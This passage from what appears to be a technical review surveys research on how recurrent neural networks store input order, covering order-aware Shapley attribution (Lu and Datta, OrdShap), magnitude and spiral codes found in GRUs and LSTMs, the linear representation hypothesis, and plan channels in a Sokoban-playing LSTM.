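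| Model and input | Ordinary Shapley value of each symbol | Occurrence score of each symbol | Order score of each symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, AB | ½ | 11/24 | 1/24 |
| P, BA | 0 | 1/24 | −1/24 |
| Q, AB or BA | ½ | ½ | 0 |

The row for BA has positive occurrence scores and negative order scores, which show that the right symbols are present in the wrong order. This solves a problem that left heatmaps blank in Hao's experiments. But the order scores are small even where order alone decides the answer, so their size is hard to interpret.

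These scores depend on what "in its place" means. In the calculation above, a fixed symbol keeps its absolute position. Lu and Datta also define a relative version, where the fixed symbols can shift along the sequence as long as they keep their arrangement. For P and AB, the relative version triples the order scores to 1/8. Comparing the two versions can reveal whether a network relies on absolute position. In the LSTM that detected a duplicate at the start, the absolute version assigned order credit to the first two symbols only, while the relative version spread it over all eight. In the LSTM that detected identical neighbours anywhere, the two versions agreed.

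Across the three LSTM tasks, the absolute scores had a correlation of 0.97 with the correct answers, compared with 0.76 for ordinary Shapley values, whose missing order scores were set to zero. Computing the absolute scores took about seven times as many runs of the network.

The scores also predicted how models would fail. HANS tests whether a model wrongly infers "The lawyers visited the doctors" from "The doctors visited the lawyers". Extra training on inverted sentences raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 58% to 67% but left the total of its order scores almost unchanged (−0.60 before, −0.58 after). Lu and Datta suspected that the model had learned to treat shared words as evidence against an inference. They tested it on pairs of identical sentences, where the inference is always valid, and its accuracy was 64%, compared with 100% for the original model.

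### OrdShap

Hill, Hill and colleagues (2025) describe their method, OrdShap, as the first, to their knowledge, to separate an input's value from its position. They do not cite Lu and Datta. OrdShap adds a full table with a score for each input at each position.

To fill in the entry for input i at position ℓ, take every ordering of the sequence that puts i at ℓ, compute i's ordinary Shapley value in each, and average the results:

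γ(i, ℓ) = Σ_S Σ_σ [ (|S| − 1)!·(n − |S|)! / ((n − 1)!·n!) ] · [ v(S, σ) − v(S without i, σ) ].

Here S ranges over the sets that contain i, and σ ranges over the orderings with i at position ℓ. v(S, σ) is the model's output after reordering the inputs by σ and deleting those not in S. With two symbols, A comes first in only one ordering, so each entry is a single Shapley value.

| | A first | A second | B first | B second |
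|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| Q | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Two summary scores follow from each input's entries. The value score is their average, which is ¼ for both symbols in P and ½ in Q. The position score is the slope of the straight line that best fits the entries:

β_i = Σ_ℓ (ℓ − ℓ̄)·(γ(i, ℓ) − γ̄_i) / Σ_ℓ (ℓ − ℓ̄)²,

where ℓ̄ is the average position and γ̄_i is the value score. In P, the A gets −½, because its importance falls when it moves later, and the B gets +½. In Q, both get 0.

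Because the position score is a slope, it can be zero even when position has a strong effect. For example, if an input matters only in the middle of three places, its entries are 0, 1 and 0, and its position score is zero. The table is also the same for AB and BA, since it averages over all orderings. To explain a particular sequence, one has to look up the entries for the positions its inputs occupy.

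Even the full table does not show which other input an input's position is relative to. For the sequence A d B, where d is a distractor, P gives these entries:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | ½ | ¼ | 0 |
| B | 0 | ¼ | ½ |
| d | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model that never compares A with B can produce the same table as P. It gives A ½, ¼ or 0 points for being first, second or third, gives B 0, ¼ or ½ for the same positions, and adds the two scores. The models differ on d A B, where P outputs 1 and the other outputs ¾, but averaging removes this difference from the table. OrdShap can show that the output rises when A comes early and B comes late, which is weaker than showing that A must come before B.

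### Tests on formulas, patients and film reviews

Hill and colleagues did not test OrdShap on a recurrent network. Their synthetic models were formulas that add up a value for each of ten symbols. For instance, one symbol was worth 0.1·i² + 2 at position i, and another was worth 2 everywhere. OrdShap's two summary scores separated all seven kinds of symbol, while the existing methods mixed the effects. But each symbol's value depended only on its own position, so these formulas resemble the model that adds points more than they resemble P.

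The other tests used transformers. BERT models read up to 150 codes for tests and drugs from the first 12 hours of a patient's stay in intensive care, taken from the MIMIC-III and eICU collections of hospital records, and predicted either death or a stay of at least three days. A DistilBERT model classified IMDB film reviews, with whole sentences as the inputs. For 200 cases per task, the researchers moved the inputs with the largest position scores towards the end or the beginning, depending on the sign, and measured how the probability of the model's original answer changed as they moved more inputs. A higher number means the scores were a better guide to raising that probability.

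| Task | OrdShap position score | Best other method | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| eICU, length of stay | 0.885 | 0.783 | 0.761 |
| eICU, death | 0.963 | 0.792 | 0.781 |
| MIMIC-III, length of stay | 0.809 | 0.764 | 0.752 |
| MIMIC-III, death | 0.808 | 0.783 | 0.783 |
| IMDB | 0.883 | 0.874 | 0.870 |

The other methods were unlikely to do well here because their scores do not indicate which way to move an input. A more informative result is that order had a large effect on the eICU models and almost none on the sentiment model.

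The value score did best in nine of ten comparisons that deleted inputs from shuffled sequences or kept only the highest-scoring ones. In the five that kept inputs, its lead over the next method was at most 0.007, smaller than the standard error.

Computing the table exactly would take 2^n deletions for each of n! orderings, or about 3.7 billion combinations for ten inputs, so Hill and colleagues estimate it from samples. On the MIMIC-III length-of-stay task, ordinary Shapley values took 0.7 seconds per patient, OrdShap's two summary scores took 27 seconds, and the full table took 23 minutes.

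### Sequences unlike the training data

Suppose A came before B in every training sequence. P and Q then fit the data equally well, and nothing in training determined how the network should respond to BA. Its response may reveal a rule about order, or it may be arbitrary.

Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, raised this objection to methods that shuffle one column of a data table. Shuffling the column for pregnancy, for example, produces pregnant men. They simulated 2,000 observations of five features with equal true effects, two of them strongly correlated and the other three independent. Shuffling made the correlated pair look more important in random forests and neural networks, which had to extrapolate to combinations that never occurred in training. Linear regression, which extrapolated correctly, ranked all five equally. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues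 (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, extended the objection to common ways of computing Shapley values, because deleting an input can also create an impossible case. Arras and colleagues gave a similar explanation for occlusion's failure on their subtraction task.

Lu and Datta accept that their shuffled sentences may be unnatural, but reply that they want to explain the model, not the data. This reply is fair if the question is how the network would respond to BA, but weaker if the question is whether the network uses order on the inputs it normally receives.

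The objection applies much less when shuffling has no effect. In *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) shuffled parts of the preceding 300 words for an LSTM language model. Word order within 20-word windows mattered a great deal for the most recent 20 words and far less beyond them. Shuffling or reversing everything more than 50 words back made no difference, although replacing those words with random text did. They note that the network never saw shuffled text in training, so the measured losses are upper bounds. The effect on nearby words may be exaggerated, but unfamiliarity cannot easily explain why distant shuffling did no harm.

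Training a new network on shuffled data avoids the mismatch. *What's Going On in Neural Constituency Parsers?*, a 2018 study of LSTMs that work out the grammatical structure of sentences, trained a parser with the order of distant words destroyed. This parser did worse than the normal one even when a moderately large window of nearby words stayed in order, so the order of distant words was useful for this task. However, retraining shows what a network loses when order is unavailable, not what the original network had stored.

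Another option is to allow only realistic changes. Borgonovo and colleagues do this for data tables by replacing a value only with others that are plausible given the remaining features. In the 1997 temporal order task, this would mean swapping the two relevant symbols and leaving everything else in place. XY then becomes YX, and both are ordinary training sequences. OrdShap would also move an X to step 80, where no X ever appeared. Its extension for inputs that belong together, such as the codes from one hospital visit, only averages positions within each group and still uses every ordering.

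### The mechanism behind the scores

A realistic swap provides evidence about the memory. If swapping A and B changes the answer, the final memory must have changed too. If each order always gives a different answer from the other, wherever the symbols appear, the output layer is a fixed rule that separates the two orders. An unchanged answer, as with the rearranged word lists of Armeni and colleagues, is less conclusive.

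None of these scores shows where an LSTM stores the order. One LSTM could compute P with a conditional input gate, another with feedback through the candidate value, and a third with a forget gate and a second cell that corrects for elapsed time. If their answers agree on every reordered and shortened sequence, Shapley values, Lu and Datta's scores and OrdShap are identical for all three. Contextual decomposition gives each cell a share, but it calculates that share from a single run, without testing how the answer would change if the cell held a different value. To find the cells that store the order and show that the answer depends on them, researchers have to read the memory and change it.

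## 2024 to 2026: reading order from the memory itself

A network that can repeat a random sequence must have stored its order. In 2024, Csordás and colleagues trained GRUs to do this, so they knew the order was stored and could study how. They found that networks differing only in size encoded order in two different ways. The usual probes and interventions detected one encoding but almost completely missed the other.

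### Looking for a place for each position

Csordás and colleagues trained GRUs with 48 to 1,024 units on a million sequences, each with one to nine tokens chosen at random from 30 symbols. After a start marker, the GRU had to repeat the tokens in order, receiving its own previous output as input at each step. The two smallest sizes repeated 95% and 97% of new sequences without error, and the larger ones repeated practically all of them.

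The first hypothesis was that each position has its own linear subspace, a set of directions in the memory along which values can be replaced without changing the rest. Such a subspace may be spread over many units, so the researchers trained a rotation of the memory's axes and assigned each rotated axis to at most one position, keeping the GRU's weights fixed. They tested the result with interchange interventions. Suppose the GRU reads PBQD in one run and ARCS in another. If positions 1 and 3 have their own subspaces, copying the contents of those subspaces from the second run into the first should make the network output ABCD.

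This worked for the two largest sizes. The second hypothesis, that the memory has a subspace for each pair of neighbouring tokens, also explained the middle sizes but not the smallest.

The third came from recordings of the update gate z, which sets how much of the memory the current token replaces. In a network with 1,024 units, each unit's gate closed abruptly, and different units froze at different positions. In a network with 64 units, all the gates closed gradually and together. This suggested a magnitude code, in which a token's stored vector has the same direction wherever the token occurs, and the vector's size gives the token's position. Csordás and colleagues call this an "onion representation" because each position is a layer at a different scale.

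To test it, they replaced the token at position j by adding a scaled difference to the memory:

h′ = h + s(j)·(E_new − E_old), with s(j) = g·γ^j + β·j + b.

E_old and E_new are vectors for the two tokens, and g, γ, β and b set a separate scale for each unit. The researchers trained all of these while keeping the GRU's weights fixed. An intervention succeeded if the GRU then output the sequence with only the intended change.

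| Units | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One subspace per position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| One subspace per pair of neighbours | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Scaled difference (magnitude code) | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

When Csordás and colleagues fixed γ and β at 1, so that training could no longer fit the scale to the position, accuracy was only 21%.

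### Two tokens at scales 1 and 0.1

Suppose the memory has two numbers, and tokens A and B are the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). Suppose also that the network stores the first token at scale 1 and the second at scale 0.1. The output layer decodes the memory by picking the token with the larger number. The network then subtracts that token at scale 1, which leaves the second token with the larger number.

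| Sequence | Memory | First output | Memory after subtraction | Second output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | (1.1, 0) | A | (0.1, 0) | A |
| AB | (1, 0.1) | A | (0, 0.1) | B |
| BA | (0.1, 1) | B | (0.1, 0) | A |
| BB | (0, 1.1) | B | (0, 0.1) | B |

The subtraction requires the network to know what it has just output, which is why feeding each output back matters.

A GRU can produce these scales with its update gate, z. If z is 1 for the first token and 1/11 for the second, the memory ends as 10/11 of the first token's vector plus 1/11 of the second's, a ratio of 10 to 1. A third token at a tenth of the second's scale needs z = 1/111. To produce these scales, the gate must depend on the memory. If z depended only on the current symbol, the second A in AA would always get a larger share than the first, because the second's share would be z and the first's would be z·(1 − z). The small GRUs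 therefore use a gradual version of the first-arrival circuit, which shuts its input gate after one relevant symbol.

Csordás and colleagues also built a simplified model in which each token's scale is 0.4 times the previous one. Any factor below 0.5 works, because all later tokens together then weigh less than the current one. All five training runs of this model reached perfect accuracy. With a factor of 0.4, the ninth token's scale is only 0.0007. The GRUs could use magnitude codes even with 16-bit numbers, which are spaced at least 0.004 apart near 1. Csordás and colleagues suggest that many units store the same information, which would make up for the limited precision.

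### Why a probe can fail on a network that succeeds

In the two-token example, the two numbers always add up to 1.1, so a linear probe can only apply one threshold to the second number. That number is 0 for AA, 0.1 for AB, 1 for BA and 1.1 for BB, so the second token alternates between A and B as the number rises. No single threshold separates the As from the Bs, and the best one gets three out of four right. With nine tokens, the memory would have 512 possible values, and the last token would alternate in the same way from each value to the next.

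The table shows how often different decoders recovered the sequence from the final memory. The middle column is for GRUs trained without receiving their own outputs, which rules out decoding by subtraction.

| Decoder | 64 units, outputs fed back | 64 units, no outputs fed back | 1,024 units, outputs fed back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 1% | 89% | 99% |
| Small nonlinear network | 4% | 95% | 100% |
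| New GRU that does not receive its outputs | 25% | 98% | 100% |
| New GRU that receives its outputs | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Probe that subtracts each token it names | 97% | 96% | 100% |

The second row shows that making the probe nonlinear is not enough to read this code. Adi and colleagues used a similar probe to find word order in sentence vectors. The 64-unit GRUs stored the whole sequence, but a probe that predicts every token at once can't retrieve it.

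The middle column also shows that size alone does not determine the code. Without fed-back outputs, GRUs with 64 units used subspaces for pairs of neighbours (95% intervention accuracy), and the scaled difference worked only 41% of the time. With fed-back outputs, a network of the same size can use just 30 directions at different scales. Storing each position separately would require 270 directions (30 × 9), more than the 64 dimensions available.

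A successful intervention does not by itself show which code a network uses. The scaled-difference intervention worked 94% of the time on the largest networks, even though these have a subspace for each position. Csordás and colleagues think it worked because those networks also close their gates in sequence, which a set of units with different decay rates can imitate. The evidence for a magnitude code in the small networks therefore combines three findings. The scaled-difference intervention works, the subspace intervention fails, and the gates close gradually.

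Repeating nine random tokens is a toy task that suits a magnitude code, because the network needs the tokens in the order of their scales. Such a code cannot give direct access to, say, the fifth token. Csordás and colleagues used GRUs rather than LSTMs because an LSTM has two states to intervene on, the cell and the hidden state. They expected LSTMs to benefit from the same code but did not test any.

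### A spiral in an LSTM

In October 2026, *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (Momeni, Fried and colleagues) tested an LSTM that earlier researchers had trained to repeat the 30,000 most frequent English words, phoneme by phoneme. Its encoder and decoder have 128 units each. The network has to distinguish words like "gum" and "mug", which have the same phonemes in a different order. It correctly repeats 97.25% of invented words that follow English sound patterns.

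Momeni and colleagues measured how much each phoneme changed the encoder's cells and hidden state. The change was largest for the first phoneme and shrank with position, as in a magnitude code. But the direction of the change also varied with position. The more two occurrences of a phoneme differed in their position within a word, the less alike the changes they caused.

In an LSTM, some of the turning this measurement detects could come from earlier phonemes fading rather than from how the network stores the current one. A cell changes by w − (1 − f)·c(t−1) at each step, and the second term is the fading of what the cell already held.

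Interventions on the finished memory avoid this problem. The researchers tried to replace one phoneme, such as the N in "ant" with an S, by adding a scaled difference as Csordás and colleagues had done. In their "spiral" version, the difference both shrinks and rotates with position:

z′ = z + R(p)·s(p)·(x_new − x_old).

Here z is the combined cell and hidden state, p is the phoneme's position, s(p) shrinks as p increases, and R(p) rotates pairs of dimensions by angles proportional to p. The spiral worked better than both the original magnitude formula and separate subspaces for positions. A control indicated that the improvement came from the rotation itself, not the extra parameters.

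Edits failed more often when they would have produced a sequence of sounds that English does not allow. The code therefore depends partly on what the network has learned about English. Researchers could not have seen this effect using random sequences. An intervention can fail because its target is unlike the training data, even if the researcher has located the position correctly.

The study also found that activity in part of the human auditory cortex changes less from one phoneme to the next as a word goes on. This is consistent with a shrinking magnitude but does not distinguish the spiral from the original code.

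### Is a magnitude code really non-linear?

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent features of their input as directions in their internal state. Lewis Smith (2024), in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguished a strong version, in which every feature is a direction, from a weak one, in which some features are. Csordás and colleagues offer their small GRUs as a counterexample to the strong version only. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, accept the GRUs as a counterexample, along with the circular codes that some language models use for days of the week and months.

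The circular codes violate a different assumption, which is that each feature lies along a one-dimensional line. *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (Engels, Liao and colleagues, 2024) disputes this claim, which it describes as one of two that make up the linear representation hypothesis. The other is that the internal state is a sum of a few such features. A magnitude code is still a sum of token vectors, but it has no separate direction for each position.

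Defenders of linear methods can cite Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on records of the board game Othello, as an apparent exception that disappeared. According to Lee and colleagues, linear probes could tell black pieces from white ones only 62% to 75% of the time, which looked like evidence for a non-linear code. Probes trained instead to classify pieces as "mine" or "yours" reached 99%. Neel Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, counts this as a success for the linear representation hypothesis, since it had predicted a linear code that the first study's probes had not revealed.

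Order also becomes linear in an idealized magnitude code when the question is changed to which of two symbols came first. In the two-token example, subtracting the memory's second number from its first gives 0.9 for AB and −0.9 for BA. The sign also shows which symbol came first in longer sequences. For BAB, with scales of 1, 0.1 and 0.01, A totals 0.1 and B totals 1.01, so the difference is negative. Other tokens do not affect the result if their directions are at right angles to A and B, and 64 dimensions have room for 30 such directions. The memory then stores order in the sense defined at the start, and a linear probe for the order of A and B would detect it, although a linear probe for the whole sequence fails.

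The accuracies Csordás and colleagues report evidently measure how often a probe got the whole sequence right, because guessing would get about 3% of single tokens right, more than the linear probe's 1%. They did not train a probe for the simpler task of telling which of two given tokens came first, so their work doesn't show whether a linear probe could have done that on the small GRUs, where it almost never recovered the whole sequence.

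Another argument for expecting linear codes is that a network stores many things at once and has to read each despite interference from the rest. Interference easily corrupts magnitude codes. If the network in the example subtracts the first token of AB at scale 0.9 instead of 1, the memory becomes (0.1, 0.1) and the second token is lost, because a 10% error in the largest layer is as big as the whole next layer. This may be one reason GRUs with enough units use separate subspaces. Csordás and colleagues reply that large language models also have to fit an enormous number of features into a limited space, so similar codes could appear there, but they did not look for any.

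Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about linear representation is meaningful only for a stated model, place in the model, feature and dataset. For order, the choice of feature matters most. The same memory can linearly represent which token was at position 5 but not whether A came before B, or the reverse.

### One input at several ages

A network that must respond to an input after a delay has to track how old the input is. Sharma, Proca and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Temporal Superposition and Feature Geometry of RNNs under Memory Demands*, using recurrent networks without gates, most of which had two units. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Temporal superposition arises because even a single input needs several directions, one for each age at which the network must still remember it.

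Their task is to output at each step the number received k steps earlier. At any moment, the network must hold inputs of k + 1 different ages, from the newest to the one now due. In a network with linear updates, an input's vector at age s is

w_s = W_h^s · W_x,

where W_x maps the input into the memory and W_h is the matrix that updates the memory at every step.

For example, suppose k = 2 and W_h rotates the memory by 90° and shrinks it to 90% of its size. The output layer responds to the direction that an input has at age 2, with a weight chosen so that an input of 1 produces an output of 1 when it is due.

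| Age of an input of 1 | Its vector in the memory | Its effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | −1.23 |
| 1 | (0, 0.9) | 0 |
| 2 (due now) | (−0.81, 0) | 1 |
| 3 | (0, −0.73) | 0 |
| 4 | (0.66, 0) | −0.81 |
| 6 | (−0.53, 0) | 0.66 |

An input of age 6 causes an output of 0.66, although it was due long ago. Sharma and colleagues call this error projection interference. They use the term composition interference for inputs that combine to look like something else. Here, if a new input arrives just as an old one is due, their effects add up to −0.23.

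Many networks apply a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, to their output. The inputs of ages 0 and 4 are then harmless on their own, because their effects are negative. Half of the memory space is free of projection interference, and a network can keep inputs there until they are due. But the ReLU also turns the −0.23 into 0, so the due input disappears. The free half is therefore useful mainly when inputs are rare enough to seldom overlap.

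The trained networks behaved accordingly. Fully linear networks learned a spiral in which each input rotates and shrinks until it fades. With linear updates and a ReLU output, the best arrangement depended on how rare the inputs were. The directions from age 0 to age k covered about 90° when inputs were frequent, and about 270°, passing through the free half, when inputs were rare. Networks that also had a ReLU in the update could put all the waiting inputs in the free half and delete each one as soon as it was no longer needed, much as an LSTM does with a forget gate of 0.

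These spirals resemble the one in the word-repeating LSTM, but in the delay task older inputs are stored as smaller vectors, whereas in the LSTM the earliest phoneme causes the largest change. A large stored vector can therefore mean "early" in one network and "recent" in another, so a probe trained on one would get the order wrong in the other.

When several features compete for two units, the network tends to either keep a feature for the whole delay or drop it altogether. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), the networks kept five features with no delay, three with a delay of one step, two with a delay of two, and only one with longer delays. A network that has dropped B can still record when A arrived, but not whether B came before A.

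Shi and colleagues also note that only about 8% to 54% of the trained networks showed the arrangements that Sharma and colleagues analyse. These arrangements describe good solutions better than they describe what training usually finds. Sharma and colleagues did see the same grouping in the best networks with 100 units and 75 features, but all the inputs were independent of one another. The task also fixes the delay, so a network can succeed by tracking how old each input is without comparing two inputs.

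### Memories sorted by recency

In a related study, *Geometry of naturalistic object representations in recurrent neural network models*, Lei, Ito and Bashivan (2024) tested LSTMs, GRUs and plain recurrent networks. The networks received six images of objects in a row and had to classify whether each object had the same location, category or identity as the object one, two or three steps earlier. A separate image-recognition network converted the images into inputs for the recurrent networks. All the models scored above 90% on familiar objects seen from new angles.

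Lei and colleagues considered three ways the memory could keep the objects apart. It could keep each object in a fixed slot. It could sort objects by age, moving each one from one subspace to the next at every step. Or it could sort by age but use different subspaces for each object in the sequence.

They trained decoders to read an object's properties at the step when it appeared. These decoders did poorly on the same object at later steps, which rules out fixed slots. But they worked almost perfectly on other objects at the steps when those appeared, so new objects all enter the memory in the same form. They then calculated the rotation that carries an object's representation from one step to the next. Replacing it with the rotation for another object of the same age made little difference, but a rotation for a different age worked much worse. Objects are therefore stored by age, in the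 same way for every object, in LSTMs and the other two designs.

The large GRUs of Csordás and colleagues, by contrast, kept each token in a fixed place once its gates had closed. A likely reason is that the tasks differ. Repeating a sequence from the beginning requires a record of which token came first, however many followed, while comparing an image with the one two steps back requires a record of which image is two steps old. Both memories contain the order of the inputs, but a search for fixed slots would find it only in the GRUs.

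How well a probe works also depends on the time step and task it was trained on. A probe trained at one step may fail at the next even though the network still holds the information, because the information has moved. Probes trained on one version of the task also transferred poorly to the others in LSTMs and GRUs, but transferred well in plain recurrent networks.

Networks trained on several versions of the task kept properties that the current version did not require, so decoding a property again does not prove that the network uses it. Lei and colleagues therefore shifted the hidden state in the directions their decoders had found. The networks' responses changed, which shows that they use the relevant properties. This did not directly test the sorting by age, and the evidence for that sorting comes from decoders alone. The study also did not examine whether larger networks sort their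 memories in the same way.

### Two boxes that cross the same square

The most detailed account of a stored order in a trained LSTM concerns future moves rather than past inputs. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) reverse-engineered a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a grid. The player cannot pull a box, so a push at the wrong time can make a level unsolvable.

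The network is a convolutional LSTM, which applies the same weights at every square of the board. Its hidden state has 96 channels, each with one number per square. The researchers inspected all 96 and found that many have a simple meaning. For example, a high value at a square in a "box right" channel represents a plan to push a box to the right from that square. Some of these channels cover roughly the next 10 moves, and others cover moves up to about 50 steps ahead.

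Suppose one box will cross a square moving right, and another will later cross it moving down. The network must store both moves and their order. In recordings, a long-term channel for "down" becomes active well before the first box crosses. The short-term "down" channel stays inactive until the first move is over, then represents the later move.

Taufeeque and colleagues traced the transfer to a gate they call j, which this report calls the input gate. While the move to the right is pending, the short-term "right" channel holds the input gate of the short-term "down" channel shut. Once the box has moved, the "right" channel becomes inactive and the gate opens, letting in the signal from the long-term "down" channel, which was present all along. The first-arrival circuit works on the same principle.

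This network hardly needs to vary its forget gate. When the researchers replaced the gate with its average value at the start of each move, the share of levels solved fell by 2.66%. Doing the same to the input gate, the candidate value or the output gate left the network unable to solve any level. The test doesn't show that the network can do without forgetting, because the average value still lets the cell fade at a steady rate.

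### Which tests concern order

To check that the channels carry plans over time, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what a channel held from the previous step and let the network recompute it from the current board and the other channels. Erasing the 59 channels that represent paths lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. The difference isn't simply due to the number of channels, because erasing 37 random path channels lowered the solve rate by 41.3%.

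They also edited channels to change the agent's next action, and measured the success rate on 10,000 moves. For comparison, the table includes the probes from earlier studies of the same network.

| What they edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Channels that collect the next action for the whole board | 99.7% |
| Channels that mark the next action at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
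| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Directions found by a probe for box movement | 82.5% |
| Directions found by a probe for agent movement | 20.7% |

The agent-movement channels matter only when the agent is not pushing a box, but the test also included moves when it was pushing one. Taufeeque and colleagues say the probes did worse than the channels because the probes also put weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan. A probe can predict a move well but poorly identify what causes it.

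These experiments show that the network stores its plans in the path channels and acts on them. But none of the experiments tests the order of two stored moves, because the erasures remove the moves and the edits change only the next action. The evidence on order comes from observations of the normal network, namely the recordings at squares that two boxes cross and the measured contributions to the gates.

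One intervention comes close. When a box had two equally good routes to its target, the network normally settled on one route within a few steps. After the researchers cut the connections between the "box down" and "box right" channels, both routes stayed active. This shows that one direction can suppress another, as the account of the crossing boxes requires. But here the network will use only one of the two routes, whereas in the crossing case it has to make both moves, one after the other.

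A direct test would swap the two moves at the shared square, putting "down" in the short-term channels and "right" in the long-term ones. If these channels store the order, the first box to reach the square should now go down and the second right. The four other networks that Taufeeque and colleagues trained also had long-term and short-term channels, so the same swap could show whether they all store the order of moves this way.
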